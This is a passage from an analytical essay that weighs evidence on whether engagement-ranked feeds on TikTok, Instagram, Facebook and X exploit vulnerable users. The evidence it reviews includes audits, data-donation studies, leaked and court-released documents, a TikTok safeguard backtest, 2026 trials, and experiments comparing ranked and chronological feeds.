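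A high rate of harmful content doesn't by itself show that a feed has responded to a vulnerability. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) ran accounts with four different ages in France, Italy and Sweden. During passive scrolling, 48.6% of the content shown to an Italian account with a stated age of 19 was harmful, according to a language model that agreed only moderately with human reviewers. Searching for harmful topics produced a temporary spike in harmful content. Without a control group, an auditor could easily have mistaken the Italian figure for a response to something the account had done.

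### What a script leaves out

TikTok told the Wall Street Journal that the newspaper's bots did not behave like real users. This is a fair objection, because a person who feels low may still stop for a joke or a message from a friend, while a script programmed to linger on sad videos will do so every time. But it doesn't apply equally to every result. If two accounts differ only in what they watch, and their feeds then diverge more than those of two identical accounts would, viewing caused the divergence, though the effect on real users might be weaker or stronger. Amnesty's researchers reached a feed full of mental-health content faster by hand than with bots, because a person can recognise a sad video from its music or captions when its hashtags don't identify it as sad.

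However, feeds can differ considerably even between accounts that behave identically. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that the hashtag overlap between the feeds of two bots doing exactly the same thing averaged only 10%, compared with 35% in a study three years earlier. They also found that viewing was the strongest signal, whereas the earlier work had found that following was, but some of their conclusions changed when they measured similarity differently. Likes and follows made through TikTok's website were also missing from most accounts' data records, so the recommender may never have received them, and the comparison with viewing may not be fair.

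The more basic problem is that a script has no mood. It can show that a feed responds to behaviour that a sad person might produce, but not how often sad people behave that way, whether they wanted the videos, or how they felt afterwards. It also can't test what happens when someone's mood improves but their viewing history stays the same. A student in Manila with bipolar disorder described this to Amnesty International, saying that even on days when he was very happy, "I'm still viewing content that's very sad and depressing". TikTok's feed may have been following his past viewing, or its model may have been estimating his mood but updating that estimate slowly.

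### The feeds of people with eating disorders

Data donations avoid some of these problems. European law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can give to researchers. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed the first thousand videos in the records of 220 TikTok users. They counted a video as personalised if it resembled earlier ones, for example by having the same creator as a recent video or sharing a hashtag with one the user had liked or watched to the end. By this test, a little over half of the videos were personalised, but so were about 20% when the researchers shuffled videos between users at random. They therefore estimated the true figure at 30–50%.

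People with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for those with the least. Vombatkere and colleagues take this as evidence that likes drive personalisation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their test counts resemblance to liked videos as personalisation, so people who like a lot of videos will tend to score higher whether or not likes drive personalisation. The test would also miss most of what a mood-sensitive feed might do. If TikTok predicted from Ruth's sad songs that she might watch a clip about insomnia, the clip would probably share no hashtag with anything she had seen, and the researchers would count it as exploration.

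In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) collected 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 healthy controls. According to figures quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the first group's feeds contained 146% more videos focused on appearance, 142% more about exercise and 335% more about dieting. They also contained 4,343% more videos that promoted eating disorders, or about 44 times as many, though a multiple that large is much easier to reach if controls hardly ever saw such videos. People whose feeds leaned more towards these four categories also had more severe symptoms.

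The two groups used TikTok for about the same amount of time, so heavier use doesn't explain the difference, and likes explain little of it. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) report in a later review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. They suspect a loop driven by passive signals such as viewing time, in which someone who finds it hard to look away from a dieting video gets more of them, whether or not she wants to see them.

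TikTok could have produced these results without identifying anyone as ill. The study doesn't show whether the model internally represented which users had eating disorders or only responded to each person's interest in dieting videos. That difference may matter less for the question of exploitation, since a feed that serves dieting videos because a person struggles to stop watching them makes use of her vulnerability even if the model doesn't represent it.

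Interviews suggest that feeds are bad at distinguishing interest in a subject from a wish to get away from it. The young people with eating disorders in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* described watching a single video and then being shown more like it, a pattern the researchers named "View One, See More". In Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, many participants with eating disorders had used platforms to find self-compassion content and practical help, but some also reported seeing many dieting and fitness advertisements after they engaged with material on eating disorders. Videos about recovery and dieting share much of their vocabulary and probably some of their audience, so a system that learns which items go together could well recommend both to the same person.

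### Meta's study of 1,149 teenagers

Instagram's owner, Meta, has made a similar comparison using access that outsiders lack. Reuters reported on the internal study in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle carries the full story as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often, if ever, they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled what those teenagers had seen over three months.

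For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad, "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. This category covered posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating and negative body image. Content that Meta classed as mature, risky, cruel or distressing made up 27% of what the 223 saw, compared with 13.6% for the others.

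The researchers warned that they could not establish the direction of causation, and that teenagers who felt bad about themselves might be looking for such posts. Another problem is that the survey asked about feelings after using Instagram, so it may have picked out teenagers partly because of what Instagram had shown them. If body-focused posts upset some people, those who happen to see more of them will more often report feeling bad, even if they were no more vulnerable to begin with. A stronger study would have measured body image before the teenagers joined, then tracked what their feeds showed them.

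Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics who reviewed the research for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram was profiling vulnerable teenagers and feeding them more harmful content. The data do show unequal exposure, but "profiling" could suggest that Instagram explicitly labelled these teenagers. A deliberate match between labelled teenagers and labelled posts is less likely because Meta's screening tools, which were built to catch rule-breaking, missed 98.5% of the content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Whatever sent more of these posts to the 223 probably did not use those tools to recognise them, and a ranking model that had learned from viewing behaviour would not need the tools.

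Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He added that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers on Instagram since July 2025.

### Reading people off the model's numbers

Many recommenders represent each user as an embedding, a list of numbers learned from their behaviour. Researchers can test whether embeddings contain information about a personal attribute by training a separate, usually simple, model to predict the attribute from them. If the model predicts better than chance for people it wasn't trained on, the embeddings contain that information, whether or not anyone intended them to.

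Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, predicted personal traits from the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers. They compressed each person's Likes into 100 numbers, using a technique related to those in many recommenders. Given one Democrat and one Republican, a model using these numbers could tell which was which 85% of the time. It did much worse at predicting how satisfied people were with their lives, with a correlation of only 0.17. The researchers suggested that answers to that question vary with mood, while Likes build up over years. This suggests that stable traits are easier to predict than passing states, though a video feed that updates after every clip has a better chance of detecting a mood.

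A recommender may encode an attribute without relying on it much. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022), Ganhör, Penz and colleagues trained recommenders on film ratings and music listening. Separate models could predict users' gender from the recommenders' internal representations, although it was not among the inputs. The researchers then retrained the recommenders alongside a second model trained to predict gender, rewarding the recommenders when its predictions failed. This removed much of the information about gender, and the recommendations got only slightly worse. The recommenders had apparently encoded gender as a by-product of learning people's tastes, and it added little to the recommendations.

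A company could run the same test for mood, using people's reports of how they felt, but none seems to have published such a test of a deployed feed.

### Emotional states and advertising

The best-known evidence for explicit mood labels comes from advertising. In May 2017 *The Australian* reported that a leaked document, written by two Facebook executives in Australia, described how the company could work out from posts, photos and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or "useless", including users as young as 14. Facebook replied that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, used anonymous, aggregated data, and had never been used to target advertisements.

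Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, disputed that account in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She said that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless, and that it shared this information with advertisers. In one of her examples, a girl deletes a selfie and a beauty company takes that as a good moment to sell her something. Meta called the testimony false. Wynn-Williams left the company in 2017, so her first-hand knowledge covers roughly the same period as the memo.

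If her account is right, people at Facebook had chosen emotional categories and seen commercial value in them, which is different from a ranking model finding a useful pattern by itself. Neither the memo nor the testimony shows that the feed's ranker used those categories to choose posts. The ranker may not have needed them, because deleting a selfie is a recorded action, and a model trained on enough such deletions could learn what people tend to watch next.

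## What do leaked and court-released company documents show?

Facebook's memo about teenagers' emotions is one of many internal documents made public through leaks, lawsuits and one set of badly made redactions. These documents don't necessarily prove that recommenders learned to hook people, though campaigners often cite them as proof. Employees can know that a product is hurting its users without the company having kept it that way to increase engagement. A company can also choose engagement over safety without its ranking model having learned to put people into a state that keeps them watching.

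### Thirty points for a comment

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, made public thousands of pages of internal research and discussion that she had copied. They became known as the Facebook Papers. Some concern a 2018 change to the news feed, which the company said was meant to encourage "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported the points Facebook used to measure the change's success. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how the two people were connected. If the ranker weighted its predictions the same way, a 1% chance that Ruth would write a substantial comment counted as much as a 30% chance that she would like the post.

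Facebook's data scientists warned colleagues that the change to the feed's ranking formula was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and that misinformation and toxic posts were especially common among reshares. European political parties told the company that they had turned to more negative posts because the new feed rewarded them. These warnings are good evidence that employees knew of harm. But much of the harm came from parties and publishers adapting to the formula, which could happen without the ranker learning anything about voters' minds.

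A memo from April 2020 is better evidence about selection. A manager wrote it after she and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, discussed a proposal to make the feed less toxic. Under the proposal, the system would stop favouring posts that it expected long chains of people to reshare. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI, the company's engagement metric.

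*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how Facebook changed the weight it gave the angry-face reaction. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the angry face's weight, then set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

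Going by that last result, which is Facebook's own measurement, the company seems to have kept a harmful weight for years, even though it brought little or no benefit by the end. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that Facebook kept anger in the feed because it benefited the company. Outer-loop selection is limited to versions that someone has tried. Facebook responded to the reporting on MSI by saying that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that it has integrity teams to find and reduce the problems.

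### The body-image slides

Facebook's researchers wrote on a slide in 2019, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made the slide famous. The slide came from a programme of focus groups, diary studies and surveys by Facebook employees, who produced five presentations on teenage mental health over 18 months.

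Facebook's head of research replied within two weeks. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, pointed out that the figure was not one in three of all teenage girls, but one in three of those who said they already had body-image problems. The survey had asked teenagers which of twelve problems they had, then asked those with each problem whether Instagram made it better or worse. Girls gave these answers on four of them:

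| Problem | Better | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32% |

Body image was the only one of the twelve issues on which more girls answered "worse" than "better". Raychoudhury added that some of the other findings were based on only 40 teenagers, and that none of the research measured cause and effect.

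She is right about the denominator, and the slide's headline was misleading without it. But her point about causation also applies to the positive findings. If teenagers' own reports can't show that Instagram worsened their body image, they can't show that it relieved their loneliness either. Facebook's researchers told Wells and colleagues that causation was unclear in some of the findings.

The bigger problem with using the survey to judge what recommenders do is that its questions covered Instagram as a whole. A girl who said it made her feel worse might have been thinking of her friends' selfies, the beauty filters or the number of likes on her last photo. The researchers did warn in March 2020 that the Explore page, which an algorithm fills, could send users deep into harmful content. Meta's later study of 1,149 teenagers at least sampled what each had seen. The slides show that employees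 believed the product was hurting some of its users, but contain little about how the ranking contributed.

The researchers also proposed showing teenagers less fashion and beauty content from celebrities and more content from close friends. A colleague questioned this on the internal message board, saying celebrities with perfect lives were key to the app. A former researcher said it was difficult to get colleagues to listen: "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses."

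Facebook tested one remedy, which was to hide the number of likes on posts. Teenagers in focus groups had said that the counts made them anxious, but the pilot found no change in overall well-being. Facebook still released the feature as an option in May 2021, after executives argued that the press and parents would approve. The company made this choice for the sake of its reputation, which engagement metrics don't measure.

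### TikTok's 260 videos

TikTok judged one of its own safety tools in a similar way. The evidence became public by accident in October 2024, when a group of US states sued the company. Kentucky's lawyers had blacked out the confidential parts of their complaint, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could still copy and paste the hidden text. A judge then sealed the whole complaint. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes about 30 pages of the material, mostly summaries of TikTok's internal studies and messages.

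The best-known figure is TikTok's finding that it takes 260 videos for someone to form a habit. Kentucky's investigators added that such a user "is likely to become addicted", and that this could take under 35 minutes. Watching 260 videos takes just under 35 minutes if each lasts eight seconds, which is how short a TikTok video can be. If people watch each video for an average of 20 seconds, it takes almost an hour and a half.

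Habit is also not the same as addiction, and the 260-video threshold has more than one possible explanation. Watching that many videos may make people more likely to come back, or people who like TikTok from the start may do both without the viewing causing the return. To find out, TikTok would have to randomly vary how much new users watched. Either way, the company was studying how use becomes habitual, and habit is part of a user's state. But human analysts can study habit formation even if the recommender hasn't learned to produce it.

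TikTok gave teenagers a default prompt after 60 minutes of use a day. In tests, their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. According to the complaint, TikTok measured the tool's success by how much it improved public trust through media coverage, and one project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Manila Bulletin's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024) also reports an allegation that an executive approved the feature only on condition that it had minimal effect on "core metrics".

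A fall of a minute and a half makes almost no difference to a teenager who is trying to cut down, but it is a 1.4% drop, and Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent as significant. A company that applied Kuaishou's standard to safety features could reject even tools that reduce use too little to help anyone. In a separate complaint, the Hawaii Attorney General (2025) similarly alleges that TikTok strictly limits any change, including safety changes, that could reduce how long people stay.

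TikTok employees had also tested the feed on themselves. One reported that after following several accounts with names like "sadnotes", it took 20 minutes to fall into a "negative" filter bubble, a feed dominated by similar content. The employee said the videos were lowering their mood even though life was going well. This is one person's impression, but an automated account couldn't have reported a change in mood. CNN's Duffy describes an unsealed video from North Carolina's lawsuit in which current and former employees raise similar concerns about young users.

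TikTok accused the states of cherry-picking misleading quotes and taking outdated documents out of context, and pointed to its default time limits and privacy settings for under-16s. The material shows that employees knew of possible harm and, if the allegation about core metrics is accurate, that engagement goals limited what they could do about it. Kentucky's investigators allege that TikTok adjusted the algorithm to show fewer people it considered unattractive. This is the only explicit account of a changed feed in the material, and it describes a change made by people rather than learned by the system.

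### A safeguard withheld from 15 million people

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of similar videos on subjects such as loneliness and extreme dieting, which could cause problems when watched in clusters. By early 2022 it had given the new version to 90% of its US users. It kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old version as a control group to measure the change's effect, a kind of A/B test called a backtest.

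The public learned of the control group in August 2026 from Olivia Carville, a reporter at Bloomberg Businessweek. In *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*, Carville (2026) writes that TikTok had handed over a confidential document in litigation and that it remains under court seal. According to her original article, reprinted in the blog post *The Headline Shook Me*, members of TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote the document, a 14-page review, in March 2023, after Businessweek asked for comment on a story about teenage users.

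The review concerned a 16-year-old in New York who had died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly assigned his account to the control group on 25 January, and the reviewers wrote that the safeguards "did not take effect on this user by design". They examined the 7,563 videos in his feed during his last two weeks. They classed 73% as having themes such as sadness without breaking TikTok's rules, and found that almost 10% broke them. They thought his searches for certain songs had probably prompted the algorithm to keep showing him such videos.

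They also recorded that TikTok had left people out to strike "a delicate balance" between keeping people safe and being able to measure how the change affected daily active users and other core metrics. They recommended reducing the control group to less than 1% of users and keeping the same people in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. According to an update in the review, the smaller group would still leave at least 1.8 million people without the safeguard.

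TikTok told Businessweek that the test was routine, that it was meant to check whether safety changes were working as intended, and that the company has since refined its methods. A control group is a good way to test a safeguard, but TikTok would be able to tell from its own logs within days whether the new version was breaking up repetitive feeds. A very large group and a very long test are more useful for detecting small effects on how often people come back.

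By the usual rule for sample sizes, if half of all users open the app on a given day, a test with 15 million people in each group can detect a difference of about 0.05 percentage points in that share, or roughly 80,000 daily users out of 150 million. With 1.5 million in each group, the smallest detectable difference is about three times as large. By this estimate, withholding the safeguard from an extra 13.5 million people made TikTok's test about three times as precise. The real test compared unequal groups, which changes the figures a little.

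A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team, who had not known about the experiment, told Businessweek that such tests are common but that the control group in this one was far too large. He thought it should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as videos about suicide. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"* notes that TikTok did not directly address his criticisms.

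### Why the experiment matters, and what it leaves open

This is the clearest documented case of outer-loop selection, because the reports describe nearly every part of the process. TikTok had two versions of a recommender that differed in how much they let distressing videos accumulate. It randomly assigned people to one version or the other and measured whether they kept using the app. The test could last up to a year, long enough for a feed to change someone's habits and for the change to show up in the company's metrics. Earlier examples of A/B tests favouring a harmful ranker were hypothetical, but TikTok had built the testing system and applied it to a safety feature.

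The published accounts don't establish whether the safer feed reduced engagement, or whether TikTok would have withdrawn the safeguard if the metrics had fallen. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* raises the second question. It also notes that Google tends to try new features on a small group first, so giving the safeguard to 90% of users suggests that TikTok already expected to keep it. A letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2026) requested the complete results and every metric TikTok had used.

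The case shows that TikTok was prepared to leave millions of people with a feed it considered less safe to learn what it would lose by making the feed safer, but it isn't evidence that TikTok chose the more harmful version because it was more engaging. As far as outsiders know, most users got the safer version and kept it.

The case is even weaker evidence of what the algorithm had learned. Carville describes the boy's feed as repetitive content that the algorithm predicted he would want to watch. Either a myopic or a long-horizon system could have produced such a feed, whether or not it represented his mood. The review covers only one account, so it can't separate the effect of the videos on him from the effect of his state on what he watched. TikTok told Congress in May 2023 that it did not believe use of the platform had caused users to take their own lives.

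TikTok was well placed to test whether feeds change their users, because randomly assigning millions of people to more and less repetitive feeds is almost exactly the experiment needed. Surveying a few thousand people in each group about their mood, at the start and after three months, would have been enough to detect a moderate effect. The published accounts mention daily users and core metrics, but no such survey.

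New York's lawsuit against TikTok alleges another experiment on people who wanted a different feed. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports allegations that a judge unsealed in October about "Algo Refresh", TikTok's tool for resetting a user's recommendations. The state says that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of people who pressed the button a version that did nothing, then compared their time on the app and the advertising revenue with those of people who got the real reset.

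People who ask for a reset differ from people who don't, so giving some of those who ask a fake button isolates the effect of the reset itself. TikTok could use the result to estimate how much time on the app and revenue its accumulated predictions about a person add. But these users had said they didn't want the feed those predictions produced, and a product manager objected internally that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature about transparency and control. TikTok responded that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features, and it has broadly denied New York's claims.

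### Evidence from the 2026 trials

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from eleven. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her mental health problems and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. Both companies disagreed with the verdict. Their lawyers had emphasised that her medical records indicated abuse at home and that her therapist never recorded social media as a cause.

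The verdict covers one plaintiff and several features together. Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters, partly because US law protects platforms from liability for what users post. A chronological feed could have all of those features, so the verdict is weak evidence about ranking.

Jurors also saw an internal memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though its minimum age was 13. Zuckerberg, when questioned about such documents, asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. Teenagers had given Instagram's researchers one reason years earlier, saying they wanted to spend less time on the app but lacked the self-control.

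Documents like these are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. Four companies handed over more than six million before the trial, and the plaintiffs' lawyers picked out the most damaging. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Norring (2026) quoted a YouTube document as "Vision, we aspire to create an app that is … addictive." The omitted words might change the meaning. Even an accurate quotation can mislead readers about how often something happened. A better guide to how strongly a company favours engagement over safety would be a list of every safety feature its staff proposed, with each feature's measured effect on engagement and what managers decided. The senators asked TikTok for part of such a list, including any safety features it had dropped or altered because of their effect on engagement.

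PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 47 states. Even a settlement this large does not establish that the claims were true. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it prefers a known cost to the risk of a larger one and more weeks of damaging testimony.

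George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and early 2023, told a jury in Oakland about "Take a Break", a tool that suggested a ten-minute pause after a long session. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports his estimate that about two in every thousand teenage users used such features each week. Someone at Instagram proposed turning the reminder on by default, but the company refused because it considered the trade-off with core metrics undesirable.

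This is direct evidence of a company putting engagement ahead of a safety feature, although the feature was a reminder and not part of the recommender. Volichenko described a fear that the change would cause large declines in engagement, which several levels of leadership would have to explain. The expected loss was apparently enough to stop the proposal. It may have been exaggerated, since TikTok's default prompt reduced teenage viewing by only a minute and a half a day, but Instagram's reminder was to take a ten-minute break and might have reduced use more.

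## Does engagement ranking serve what users say they want?

At the Los Angeles trial, Zuckerberg asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. One possible answer is that the impulse to keep scrolling differs from the judgement people make afterwards about whether the evening was well spent. If so, a platform can profit from reactions that its users don't endorse, even if its feed doesn't change anyone.

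### Two selves and one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, the impulsive self reacts first. With probability $p$, the video appeals to it and Ruth goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets value $v$ from each video while it is still interested, and after each video its interest continues with probability $q$. Every video also costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. Her expected session length, $T$, and net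 benefit, $S$, are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the videos that Ruth's reflective self wants. The second covers the ones she watches after that because she hasn't yet reached one dull enough for her to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if it expects to be worse off.

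Suppose $W$ is 1, $v$ is 2 and $q$ is 0.9, so that Ruth wants ten videos on average.

| Moreishness ($p$) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As a platform gradually makes its videos more moreish, Ruth's viewing almost doubles, and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness ($p$) varies, the value that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

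Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If better videos raised $q$ to about 0.93, Ruth would again watch 14 videos, but her net benefit would be 14 instead of 6. An A/B test that measured only session length would give the same result in both cases. This problem arises even though the platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, because it assumes that whatever people do is what they want.

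Users may gain from some increase in $p$ if the more moreish videos are also better. The model therefore shows how a feed could exploit people, but not whether any real feed does.

### Paying for a lock on one's own phone

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment to find out whether people use social media more than they want to (*Digital addiction*, 2026). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

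Some participants could set daily time limits for each of these, which the app enforced from the following day. The limits were optional, but 89% of this group used them, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They would pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks. People who always stopped when they wanted to would have little reason to pay for it.

The researchers paid another group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's, which suggests that using these apps makes people use them more later. This is a change in the user's state, but any enjoyable app could cause it.

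Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Overuse doesn't mean that people would be better off without the apps. The estimated loss is about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the value that a single platform provides range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

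The original paper, also called *Digital Addiction* (2022), adds evidence that people pay little attention to habit formation and only partly foresee their self-control problems. In the two-selves model, Ruth stays away once using the app leaves her worse off, but if she underestimates how long she will stay, she may keep opening it.

The experiment took place before short videos became so popular, and its participants were volunteers. Because it measured the use of whole apps rather than comparing feeds, it can't show how many of the 48 minutes are due to ranking.

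### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based timeline with a chronological one for 806 users (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based timeline would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

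The table gives the effect of engagement ranking relative to the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
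| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

If scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the engagement timeline was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. For an effect of 0.06, the figure would be 52%.

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological timeline, a respectable result given that they had picked every account in that timeline themselves. The algorithm's selection also made them happier. It failed on politics, where it chose angrier tweets that people were less keen to see.

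Readers felt happier with the engagement timeline, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would make them happier and reduce the other three emotions. They reasoned that platforms use A/B tests to find algorithms that keep people coming back, and that pleasant feelings would help. Choosing algorithms for retention evidently doesn't guarantee a feed that leaves people calm.

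Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. The political result fits exploitation, but the study didn't measure whether the unwanted political tweets contributed to that increase. It also recorded how people felt about their opponents just after reading each tweet, but not whether the feeling lasted. Milli and colleagues cite another experiment in which moving hostile posts down people's feeds did not reduce their likes and shares. If that holds generally, Twitter was annoying its users for very little gain, much as Facebook did with the weight it gave the angry-face reaction.

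### Whose values does X amplify?

People's values are another standard for judging a feed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They measured what mattered to each person using a standard list of 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and societal security. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and posts from the accounts they followed, and a language model identified the values each post expressed. This let the researchers estimate which values made X more likely to promote a post from a followed account into the For You feed.

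One study of X compared people's values with those expressed in posts, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. People's values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans. X tended to amplify posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules, and to demote posts about caring and about protecting nature.

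404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) sums up the result by saying that the algorithm learns what you hate and shows you more of it. The correlation doesn't establish this, because it appears to compare each person's values with a single set of amplification figures for all users. If most participants ranked caring near the top, the average correlation could be negative because X demoted posts about caring in everyone's feed, without learning what any individual hated. Values are also an imperfect guide to what people want to read. Someone may care a lot about security and still not want to see posts about burglaries.

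The study's data on behaviour help explain the mismatch. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, but Twitter's 2023 formula weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts.

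This explanation rests on little data. The researchers had 961 interactions from 149 people, so 6.8% would be about 65 replies. They also didn't test the feedback loop by experiment, and say future work must do so.

### How a fixed weight favours arguments

The proposed loop could work even if the recommender had no representation of anger. Suppose Ruth has a 2% chance of liking a stranger's post about the council and a 4% chance of replying to it, usually to disagree. For a friend's post about bread, she has a 20% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of replying. If likes are weighted at 0.5 and only likes and replies count, the posts' scores depend on the reply weight as follows.

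| Reply weight | Stranger's council post | Friend's bread post |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5, or 27 times a like (Twitter, 2023) | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 5 (X, August 2026, ordinary posts) | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 5 for strangers, 20 for friends (X, August 2026) | 0.21 | 0.30 |

With the 2023 weight, the council post easily ranks first. Ruth sees it and argues in the replies, which adds another reply to the training data. The model then predicts a higher chance that she will reply to similar posts, so the next version of her feed contains more of them. The weight doesn't change, and Ruth may not get any angrier, but she still ends up with a feed full of posts she objects to.

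A reply that thanks the author and one that insults him count equally in this formula. The model may represent Ruth's anger internally, but it would produce the same ranking if it had only learned which accounts people like her reply to. A feed full of provocation is therefore poor evidence of human modelling in the thick sense.

The last row of the table shows that engineers can reverse the order without a model of anger by giving more weight to replies to friends. X increased this weight in July 2026.

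### X's response

X didn't respond to 404 Media's request for comment on the study. But Nikita Bier, an adviser to X who had stepped down as its head of product earlier that month (Hutchinson, 2026, *Head of Product at X steps down*), replied in a post that the finding was "no longer true". He said the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, and that the company had known "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content".

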